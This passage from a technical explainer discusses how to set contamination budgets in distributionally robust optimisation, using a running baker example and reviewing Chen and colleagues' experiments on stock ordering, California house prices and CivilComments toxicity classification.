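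Contamination can be undetectable in unlabelled deployment data. Suppose the features determine the label in training, but a random tenth of deployment cases have the opposite label. The features have the same distribution as in training, so they give a lower limit of zero. With labels, the designer can see that each pair of features and label seen in training has become a tenth rarer, which raises the limit to 0.1. Plentiful labelled data would also let the designer train on Q directly, so a budget is most useful when such data are scarce or the contaminant may change.

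The lowest ratio is also hard to estimate from a small sample. Suppose P contains ten equally common kinds of morning and the baker observes 100 mornings in deployment. Even if nothing has changed, the kind seen least often will typically appear five or six times instead of ten. Taken at face value, that would imply contamination of 40 to 50 per cent.

### Assumptions that identify ε*

Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) defines it as estimating the share of a known distribution in a mixture, given samples from both. For example, given some reviews known to be positive, one can estimate the share of positive comments among all comments about a product. For a contamination budget, the known distribution is P, the mixture is Q, and the share is 1−ε*.

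Let k be the lowest value of dR/dP, which is also the largest share of P that could be hidden inside the contaminant. In this notation, their result is

lower limit on ε* = ε*(1 − k).

In the example, R = (0.25, 0.75) gives k = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the limit is half the true level.

If k is zero, the limit equals ε*. In 2010, Blanchard and colleagues introduced the assumption that k is zero, which they called irreducibility, and nearly all later estimators rely on it or on a stricter assumption. It holds when some kind of ordinary case never comes from the contaminant, for example when the contaminant consists only of surges to 200 loaves.

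Irreducibility can hold even when P and R have the same possible values. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two normal distributions with different means, where P's variance is at least as large as R's. Irreducibility fails if R is more spread out than P. For example, if both are normal with the same mean but R has twice the standard deviation, R's density is at least half of P's everywhere, and the lower limit is again only half of ε*.

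Zhu and colleagues found several applications in which irreducibility fails. In one, physicists measure gamma rays from a source such as caesium-137. They know the source's spectrum, P, from the laboratory, but background radiation covers the same energies and more. An estimator that assumes irreducibility attributes some of the background to the source, so it underestimates contamination, and more data do not correct the error.

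*Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) makes the proportion unique by convention, using a max-canonical form that gives P the largest share it could have. For a contamination budget, this is the most optimistic choice.

The designer generally cannot test for irreducibility either. As Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) explain in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, irreducibility is a condition on the contaminant, which nobody observes separately. P and Q determine only the largest share of P that one could remove from Q.

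A little more information can settle the matter. Zhu and colleagues show that it is enough to know, for one kind of case, the probability s that a deployment case of that kind is ordinary. Then

1 − ε* = s × (density ratio dQ/dP for that kind of case).

Suppose the baker investigates a sample of quiet mornings in deployment and finds that a closed road caused one in nine, while the rest were ordinary. Then 1 − ε* = 8/9 × 0.9 = 0.8, so ε* is 0.2, and the baker doesn't need to investigate any busy mornings. An upper bound on s also helps. If the baker can say only that at most 95 per cent of quiet mornings are ordinary, the lower limit on ε* rises from 0.1 to 0.145.

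Kanamori and colleagues rely on a different assumption, that two variables are independent within a component of the mixture. For each candidate ε, the baker could calculate the contaminant that it implies,

(Q − (1−ε)P)/ε,

and look for the ε at which demand for bread and demand for cake are independent. Under some technical conditions this identifies ε*, provided that the two demands really are independent on contaminated mornings. The baker can use held-out data to check whether a calculated contaminant has this property, but not to prove that the true one does.

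### Detecting a badly fitted centre

If the centre is a fitted model, the model's errors may use up part of the budget. Chen and colleagues give an easy way to check the centre mismatch ε_c, which measures how much the centre differs from P inside the bulk set S.

The designer takes a smaller region around the middle of S. Let p be the share of held-out training cases in that region, g the share of cases simulated from the centre that fall there, and G the share of simulated cases in S. If S contains at least 1−γ of P, then, apart from sampling error,

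ε_c ≥ 1 − pG/((1−γ)g).

The bound compares the region's probability within S under P, which is at most p/(1−γ), with its probability under the centre, which is g/G. To allow for sampling error, the designer increases p and G and decreases g by margins from the same DKW inequality that sets the size of S. The designer can repeat this for several regions and keep the largest result.

Suppose p = 0.40, g = 0.60, G = 0.98 and γ = 0.05. The formula gives 0.31 without margins, and 0.20 with margins for 95 per cent confidence based on 1,000 held-out cases and 10,000 simulated ones. A budget of 0.1 would then be too small to cover even uncontaminated data inside S, and improving the model would make more sense than raising the budget.

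A result of zero does not prove that the centre fits well. With these sample sizes, the check can detect a problem only if p is below about 0.51. It also detects only too much probability near the middle of S, so it misses a centre that is too spread out. Because it uses only training data, it gives no information about ε*.

### Validation data that differ from training data

Cross-validation is more useful when the held-out data differ from the training data as deployment data might. In their experiment on California house prices, Chen and colleagues trained on the eastern half of the data and tested on the westernmost fifth, leaving out the band between. They chose ε by cross-validation on geographic blocks within the eastern half, which tests each model on areas missing from its training data. This favors models that predict well in eastern areas they weren't trained on. If the West differs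 from the East more than the eastern areas differ from each other, the selected budget may be too small.

A designer can also add contamination to the validation data by hand. If the baker adds surges until they make up a fifth of held-out mornings, 120 loaves has the lowest average loss, and any budget between 1/11 and 3/11 leads to that plan. If surges make up only a twentieth, 110 loaves has the lowest average loss. The selected budget therefore depends on the share of surges the baker adds. That share is a guess about ε*, and validating on the altered data does not make it more accurate.

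For CivilComments, Chen and colleagues used minimax validation, which selects the settings that perform best in the worst group. This requires group labels in the validation data, as did model selection in the DORO experiments. Small groups also give noisy results. In a group of 50 comments, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the budget that scores best among many candidates may do so partly by luck.

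Choosing the budget only by the worst group's loss also ignores the average loss, so a tiny improvement in that group can justify a large increase in loss everywhere else. The designer must already know the groups, and a budget that works well for them may not suit a contaminant that resembles none of them.

### Counting abnormal periods

When abnormal periods are easy to recognise, their past frequency is the most direct evidence about ε*. In *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity*, Shyamalkumar and Wang (2026) choose investments for a market that is sometimes normal and sometimes under stress. As a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate, they count three major crashes in 40 years (2002, 2008 and 2020), which suggests a weight of 3/40 = 0.075 on the stressed state.

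They then allow for error in both the weight and the contaminant. Their ambiguity set contains every

Q = (1−q)P + qR, with q between 0.075 − h and 0.075 + h,

where h is a margin that the designer chooses (they call it ε). R must lie in a Wasserstein ball around a stress scenario, which is the designer's best guess at how returns behave in a crash. One large Wasserstein ball around the whole mixture could cover the same distributions, but they reject it because it would also include many that do not resemble a market with two regimes.

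Suppose the baker's stress scenario is a demand of 180 loaves, and the ball has a radius of 10. The worst contaminant is then a demand of 190, which gives a loss of 640 if the baker makes 110 loaves and 560 if the baker makes 120. At the estimated weight of 0.075, making 110 loaves has the lower expected loss, 96.1 against 97.5. Adding a margin of h = 0.025 lets the opponent raise the weight to 0.1, and making 120 loaves then has the slightly lower expected loss, 110.0 against 110.8.

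Unlike the forward contamination set, this set excludes P, because Shyamalkumar and Wang require h to be smaller than the estimated weight. The designer assumes that some stress will occur.

Three crashes are too few to estimate the annual frequency precisely. If years are independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 20 per cent. The estimate also depends on what counts as a crash and how long each one lasts. Including the crash of October 1987, which also falls within the 40 years before the paper, would raise the estimate to 10 per cent. If each of the three crashes disturbed the market for two years instead of one, the estimate would be 15 per cent.

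If the records used to estimate P include the crash years, the designer must first remove those years, or the method will count them twice. A frequency also covers only the kinds of trouble that have happened before, and that frequency may change.

### Looking at the whole trade-off

A designer can solve the problem for many budgets and compare the results instead of estimating ε*. Gotoh and colleagues recommend doing this with a plot of expected cost against sensitivity. For the baker, going from 110 to 120 loaves lowers the worst loss by 10 for each unit of extra average loss. Going from 120 to 145 lowers it by only 2.7 per unit, and going from 145 to 146 by 0.7, so many bakers would stop at 120.

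Gotoh and colleagues mention another rule, which sets the budget from a limit on the worst-case expected cost. If the baker's limit is 150 a day, the largest allowable budget is the ε at which 60 + 580ε reaches 150, or about 0.155.

Both approaches show how much average performance the baker gives up for protection, but not how likely the baker is to need it. A bend in the curve is not evidence about surges, and its apparent position can depend on the scale of the axes. The baker can, however, work out how frequent surges would have to be for a choice to do best on average. Baking 120 loaves does better on average than baking 110 only if surges come more often than one morning in eleven, so a baker who thinks they are rarer but still prefers 120 is accepting a lower average in exchange for protection.

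### A fact about the world or a preference

A designer who sets ε by counting crashes or estimating mixture proportions is claiming that at most this share of cases will come from the contaminant. Reliable deployment data that put the lower limit on the contaminant's share at 0.1 would refute a claim of 0.05. The same data cannot show that a budget is too high, because every ε above that limit also fits them.

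A designer who chooses from the trade-off curve treats ε as a preference. As Chen and colleagues note, Tsang and Shehadeh likewise treat their weight on the worst case as a level of caution, not as a contamination rate. Counting unusual cases could not prove a weight of 0.3 wrong. The weight is justified because the designer has seen how much the extra protection lowers average performance and accepts that reduction.

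Under either reading, the worst-case risk is guaranteed to bound the expected loss only if ε* is at most ε. Supporting that condition requires evidence about ε*. Choosing the ε that does best in validation doesn't provide this evidence, because validation only compares models on the data the designer happened to hold out.

Evidence may only narrow the choice. Suppose a similar town recorded surges on three of 40 mornings, which gives the same interval of 1.6 to 20 per cent. The baker can then reject 145 loaves, which is the best plan only at budgets above 3/11. But the interval includes frequencies on both sides of 1/11, so until more records arrive, the baker has to choose between 110 and 120 loaves by preference.

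## Measured effects on average and worst-case performance

Chen and colleagues tested the bulk-set method on three tasks: ordering stock, predicting house prices and classifying online comments. In the first two, the test data could follow a different distribution from the training data. Most of the averages they report are therefore taken under the test distribution Q, whereas the theoretical result covers only the average loss under P, A(θ), which cannot fall as the budget rises.

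A method can thus lower both average and worst-case loss in a shifted test while still raising average loss under ordinary conditions. For example, if surges occur on a fifth of mornings, the baker's ten extra loaves lower both the worst loss and the average loss over all mornings, but raise the average loss on ordinary ones.

### Ordering stock before a surge

In the first experiment, a seller orders five goods at the baker's unit costs. Ordinary demand centres on 30 units of each good, with heavy tails, and demands for different goods tend to rise and fall together. In a surge, demand for all five goods jumps together, to an average of 90 for the first good and 114 for the fifth. Chen and colleagues trained each method on 2,000 ordinary cases and tested it on 500 test cases, with surges at a rate of 0, 10 or 20 per cent. They repeated this 100 times.

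| Method | Where its demand scenarios come from | Settings tried | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk set | Bayesian model of demand | 24 budgets up to 1 | 1.3 s |
| KL set around the sample | Training sample | 24 radii up to 25 | 1.7 s |
| KL sets around 50 fitted models, averaged | Bayesian model of demand | 24 radii up to 25 | 2.4 s |
| KL set around one combined prediction | Bayesian model of demand | 24 radii up to 25 | 3.6 s |
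| Outlier-robust Wasserstein | Training sample | 21 outlier fractions below 0.5 | 23.5 s |

The score for each setting was half the sum of the mean and standard deviation of the test costs. With 10 or 20 per cent surges, the bulk-set method had the lowest score and the best combinations of mean and variance. The averaged KL method came close at small radii.

Without surges, the bulk-set method at large budgets scored worse than outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO and the averaged KL method, but at its best budget it scored about as well as the best competing methods. Its weaker performance on clean data therefore came from setting the budget ε too large, which the seller cannot rule out in advance.

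The score measures spread rather than the worst case, and it can favour a plan with a higher average cost. The baker's plans show how:

| Loaves | Average loss, no surges | Score, no surges | Average loss, 20% surges | Score, 20% surges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 52 | 42.6 | 185.6 | 227.2 |
| 120 | 60 | 51.2 | 176.0 | 205.5 |
| 145 | 135 | 88.7 | 196.0 | 161.9 |

With 20 per cent surges, baking 145 loaves gives the best score of the three options but also the highest average loss. A baker who cares only about average loss should bake 120.

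For each of the five goods, the order with the lowest average cost covers demand in 8/11 of cases, or about 73 per cent. For the first good, this order is about 37 units without surges, 40 with surges in 10 per cent of cases and 47 with surges in 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, raising the order from 37 to 47 units lowers both the average cost and the spread. Beyond 47, the average rises while the spread keeps falling for a time. An order of 47 units is about half of what customers want in a surge, so a seller who minimises average cost accepts large shortages on those days.

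### How well the surges suited the method

The surges were a favourable test because they were roughly the kind of shift the method was trained to handle. With the experiment's parameters, their centre lies inside the bulk set S, a little under two thirds of the way to its edge. They also raise demand for all five goods together, and the worst loss in S for a seller with moderate orders lies in that direction. Sudden collapses in demand would have penalised the method's larger orders, and surges beyond the edge of S would have tested the part of the risk that training leaves out.

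The Bayesian model also had the correct form, including the exact heaviness of the tails, which a real seller would not know. Two of the KL methods shared this advantage, but the sample-based KL method and outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO did not. The Wasserstein method also protects against bad training records, but the records here were clean. Its fixed radius of 5 probably did not hurt its performance much, since Chen and colleagues saw only modest changes when they varied the radius from 0 to 50 at 20 per cent surges.

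The bulk-set method needs fewer simulated demands than the averaged KL method, an advantage that does not depend on the choice of surges. The largest loss in S has a formula, so the bulk-set method uses simulated demands only to estimate an average. Its results were almost the same with 100 simulated demands as with 4,900. The averaged KL method needed many more before its results settled, because it has to estimate a worst case from each small set of simulated demands.

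### House prices in another part of California

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used a linear model to predict Californian house prices from eight features. They trained it in the East and tested it in the far West, leaving a gap between the two regions. The West has a different mix of coastal and inland areas, so the shift is real rather than simulated, and nobody knows its ε*.

They chose each method's setting by cross-validation within the East. As a diagnostic, they also picked the setting that gave the lowest average over the worst 2 per cent of errors in the West itself, which a designer could not do in practice. Errors are in units of $10,000:

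| Method | Mean error, chosen in the East | Worst 2%, chosen in the East | Mean error, chosen in the West | Worst 2%, chosen in the West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk set | 10.69 | 23.89 | 9.31 | 21.23 |
| Wasserstein | 12.32 | 26.50 | 9.81 | 22.55 |
| KL | 12.66 | 27.64 | 11.11 | 22.41 |
| CVaR | 12.99 | 27.25 | 11.89 | 26.47 |
| Ridge regression | 13.20 | 27.66 | 9.99 | 23.99 |
| ERM | 12.66 | 27.66 | 12.66 | 27.66 |

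With settings chosen in the East, the bulk-set method's mean absolute error in the West was 13 per cent lower than that of Wasserstein DRO, its closest rival, and its error in the worst 2 per cent of cases was about 10 per cent lower. ERM has the lowest mean absolute error of any linear model on the eastern training records, so the bulk-set model could at best match it on those records. It may have been less accurate there, but Chen and colleagues report errors only for the West.

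The last two columns suggest that much of the bulk-set method's lead came from differences in how well cross-validation worked for each method. With settings chosen in the West, its lead over Wasserstein DRO in mean error shrinks to 5 per cent. Ridge regression, which has no ambiguity set, then reaches 9.99, better than the bulk-set method achieved with a setting chosen in the East. That ridge setting was among the cross-validation candidates but was not selected.

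The successful ridge penalty is strong enough to shrink the weight of a feature uncorrelated with the others to a sixth of its least-squares value. Relationships between features and prices in the East evidently carried over poorly to the West, so models that relied on them less made smaller errors. The bulk-set method also penalises large weights, through M(θ), and cross-validation added 1.4 units to its mean error, compared with 2.5 for Wasserstein DRO and 3.2 for ridge regression. The smaller increase is useful to a designer who has no western data, but it is weak evidence that contamination describes the shift better than the alternatives do.

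The 100 repetitions provide little evidence about whether the result would hold elsewhere, because they all use the same eastern and western houses. This is why ERM's mean error has a standard deviation of 0.00. The bulk-set method's standard deviation of 0.72 comes from its random sampling. The method also achieved favourable combinations of mean and tail error when the gap between the two regions was narrower, but those tests used the same dataset.

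### The contribution of the fitted centre

The bulk-set method differed from the other methods in its training data as well as its objective. The other methods used the eastern records directly. For the bulk-set method, Chen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to those records and used it to simulate houses. Each simulated feature had the same distribution as the real one, and the correlations between features were similar. Each simulated price was a least-squares prediction plus normally distributed noise. They kept only the simulated houses inside S.

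The simulated prices are considerably smoother than the real ones. They follow a straight line with the same amount of noise everywhere, which the real prices may not do, and the dataset also records every real price above $500,000 as $500,000. Capping the predictions at $500,000 changed no error measure by more than 3.8 per cent, but this check did not change the training data. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on a simplified version of the East.

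An experiment in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) suggests that such an effect can be large. The researchers added data from a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to ordinary training with no worst case in the objective. This improved performance on shifted test sets by 39.7 per cent, compared with 36.1 per cent for a KL ambiguity set without the generated data. Diffusion models are far more flexible than the model of house prices, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Training the bulk-set method on the raw eastern records, or a rival on the simulated ones, would show how large the effect is for house prices.

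### A bulk set that makes ε irrelevant

In one version of the housing experiment, changing the budget has almost no effect. S normally combines an ellipsoid of features with a separate interval of prices, but in this version Chen and colleagues used a single ellipsoid around features and prices together.

The prediction error y − w·x − b is a linear function of the features and the price. Suppose the centre is symmetric in the same elliptical way as S. For any weights w, the best intercept b then makes the error zero at the centre of S. Let s(w) be the length that the ellipsoid formula assigns to the remaining error. The average absolute error inside S is c × s(w), where the constant c is the same for every w, and the largest is t × s(w), where t is the size of the ellipsoid. The worst-case risk is

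[(1−ε)c + εt] × s(w).

The budget appears only in the bracket, so the same w is best at every ε from 0 to 1. This w is also the ordinary least-squares solution for the fitted mean and covariance. A larger budget gives the designer no reason to rely less on the eastern pattern, because a joint ellipsoid contains only houses whose prices roughly follow that pattern, and the opponent therefore cannot break it.

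Real house data are not exactly symmetric, but the result held approximately. As Chen and colleagues varied ε, the mean and tail errors in the West barely changed and stayed close to those of ridge regression with a small penalty. With a joint box, which let every feature and the price take extreme values at once, small changes in ε instead made the errors change erratically when ε was small, probably because the solution jumped between corners, as the baker's solution does.

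### Adding contamination to group protection

The third experiment uses CivilComments, where the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. Each of the 16 test groups combines one of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim", with one of the two labels.

Group DRO gives each group a weight. After each minibatch, it multiplies the weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's average loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Training thus concentrates on the groups where the model does worst. Chen and colleagues add a contamination layer, which gives the objective

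(1−ε) × (highest average loss of any group) + ε × (largest loss of any single comment).

In training, a smooth maximum over minibatches of comments inside S replaces the largest loss. For every method with a robustness setting, they chose the value with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data:

| Method | Setting | Accuracy, all comments | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 89.1% | 2.2% |
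| Contamination layer without groups | ε = 0.60 | 89.9% | 18.5% |
| CVaR | Worst 5% | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| Pearson divergence set | 0.5 of the largest radius | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group DRO | None | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Group DRO on comments inside S | None | 76.8% | 45.3% |
| Group DRO with contamination layer | ε = 0.45 | 82.8% | 51.6% |

Restricting group DRO to comments inside S barely changed the results, so the filter does not explain the improvement in the last row. Random variation in training does not explain it either, because the standard deviations over 20 repetitions were at most one percentage point for group DRO with or without the layer.

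The gain in overall accuracy is consistent with the theory of the trade-off, because neither form of group DRO minimises the average loss over all comments. The gain in the worst group is more surprising, because group DRO is already trained to minimise the loss in the worst training group. If training found the best model, adding another term could not lower that loss.

The gain could have several causes. Training minimises cross-entropy, while the test counts errors on new comments. Group DRO places each comment in exactly one group, whereas the 16 test groups overlap because one comment may mention several identities. Minibatch training also only approximates the best model. Chen and colleagues varied the filter, the smooth maximum, the classifier and the number of features, but these experiments do not separate the possible causes.

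The improvement on both measures also depended on the classifier. The main experiment used a linear model based on the words in each comment, ignoring their order. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network on the same features, group DRO reached 85.6 per cent overall and 42.5 per cent in the worst group. Adding the contamination layer changed these figures to 82.9 and 48.5 per cent, a gain of 6 points for the worst group but a loss of 2.7 points overall. Doubling the number of features in the linear model did not change the general pattern.

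### How good is 51.6 per cent?

In its worst group, group DRO with the contamination layer does only slightly better than a coin toss, which would classify about half of the comments correctly, and plain group DRO does worse. The classifier is right on 82.8 per cent of all comments, so it has learned something useful, but it hardly helps the people in its worst group.

Every comment in a group has the same correct label, so ERM's 2.2 per cent accuracy means it gave nearly all comments in one group the same wrong label. Any change that makes the classifier choose the other label more often will raise accuracy in that group, including adjusting the threshold at which ERM calls a comment toxic. ERM with an adjusted threshold would be a useful extra baseline because it could show how much of the gain requires a robust objective.

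Chen and colleagues kept the features fixed and simple to compare training objectives, and did not try to match the best available classifiers. Better features may matter more than the objective. In the DORO experiments by Zhai and colleagues, ERM reached 64.6 per cent in its worst group on the same benchmark. The two setups differ in several ways, but the gap between their ERM results is larger than any gain from changing the objective in either experiment. Whether a contamination layer would still help a strong language model on this task remains open.

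### Run times

The bulk-set method was also the fastest in the first two experiments. For house prices it took 1.4 seconds, including cross-validation, compared with 5.5 for CVaR, 6.2 for Wasserstein DRO, 14.4 for the Pearson divergence and 41.9 for KL. On CivilComments, the contamination layer added only 5 to 7 per cent to the running time of group DRO, because ordinary model training took up most of it.

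Some of this speed comes from the formula for M(θ), which adds only 32 pieces to the problem in the stock experiment, however many demands the designer simulates. The bulk-set method also solved a smaller problem there, with 1,250 simulated demands compared with 2,500 for the two KL methods that used the Bayesian model. Chen and colleagues defend this difference by arguing that the bulk-set method needs fewer simulations.

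Run times also depend heavily on programming. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DRO*, present a Python library with 14 kinds of ambiguity set and measure how much faster each method becomes when the software processes constraints in bulk and uses approximations:

| Method | 1,000 cases, before | 1,000 cases, after | 10,000 cases, before | 10,000 cases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.84 s | 0.18 s | 32.2 s | 2.25 s |
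| Total variation | 4.03 s | 0.08 s | 44.7 s | 0.94 s |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein | 114 s | 11.8 s | 9,977 s | 141 s |

Better code made outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO about ten times as fast at 1,000 cases and 71 times as fast at 10,000. In the stock experiment, the bulk-set method was 18 times as fast as outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, and implementation could explain part of that difference. It probably does not explain all of it, because outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO was still the slowest of the seven methods that Liu and colleagues timed, even with the better code. The smaller speed differences between the bulk-set and KL methods are less certain.

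SkWDRO is another library for Wasserstein methods. Its developers compared it with the same Python library on linear regression and found that the two had similar accuracy and that SkWDRO's run times were often similar or better.

### Comparisons across studies

Rankings of DRO methods vary between studies. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, the KL set improved on ordinary training by 36.1 per cent and the Wasserstein set by 24.0 per cent. The housing experiment gave the opposite order. With settings chosen in the East, Wasserstein DRO lowered ERM's mean error by about 3 per cent, and KL did not lower it. With settings chosen in the West, Wasserstein improved on ERM by 23 per cent and KL by 12 per cent, but KL was slightly better in the worst 2 per cent of cases. The ranking therefore depends on tuning and on the performance measure, even within a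 single dataset.

The diffusion researchers suggest that their Wasserstein method did poorly because Wasserstein problems take a lot of computation to solve and often require approximations. That explanation does not apply to the housing experiment, because Wasserstein DRO has a simple, exact formula for linear regression with absolute loss.

A common benchmark would help, but the library of Liu and colleagues does not yet include forward contamination. It covers the total variation ball, CVaR and outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, and its developers plan to add group DRO. All the contamination-budget results above come from the inventors of the bulk-set method, and there appears to be no independent replication yet. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and one run of the housing experiment takes less than two seconds, so testing the method with the raw eastern records as its centre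 would be quick.
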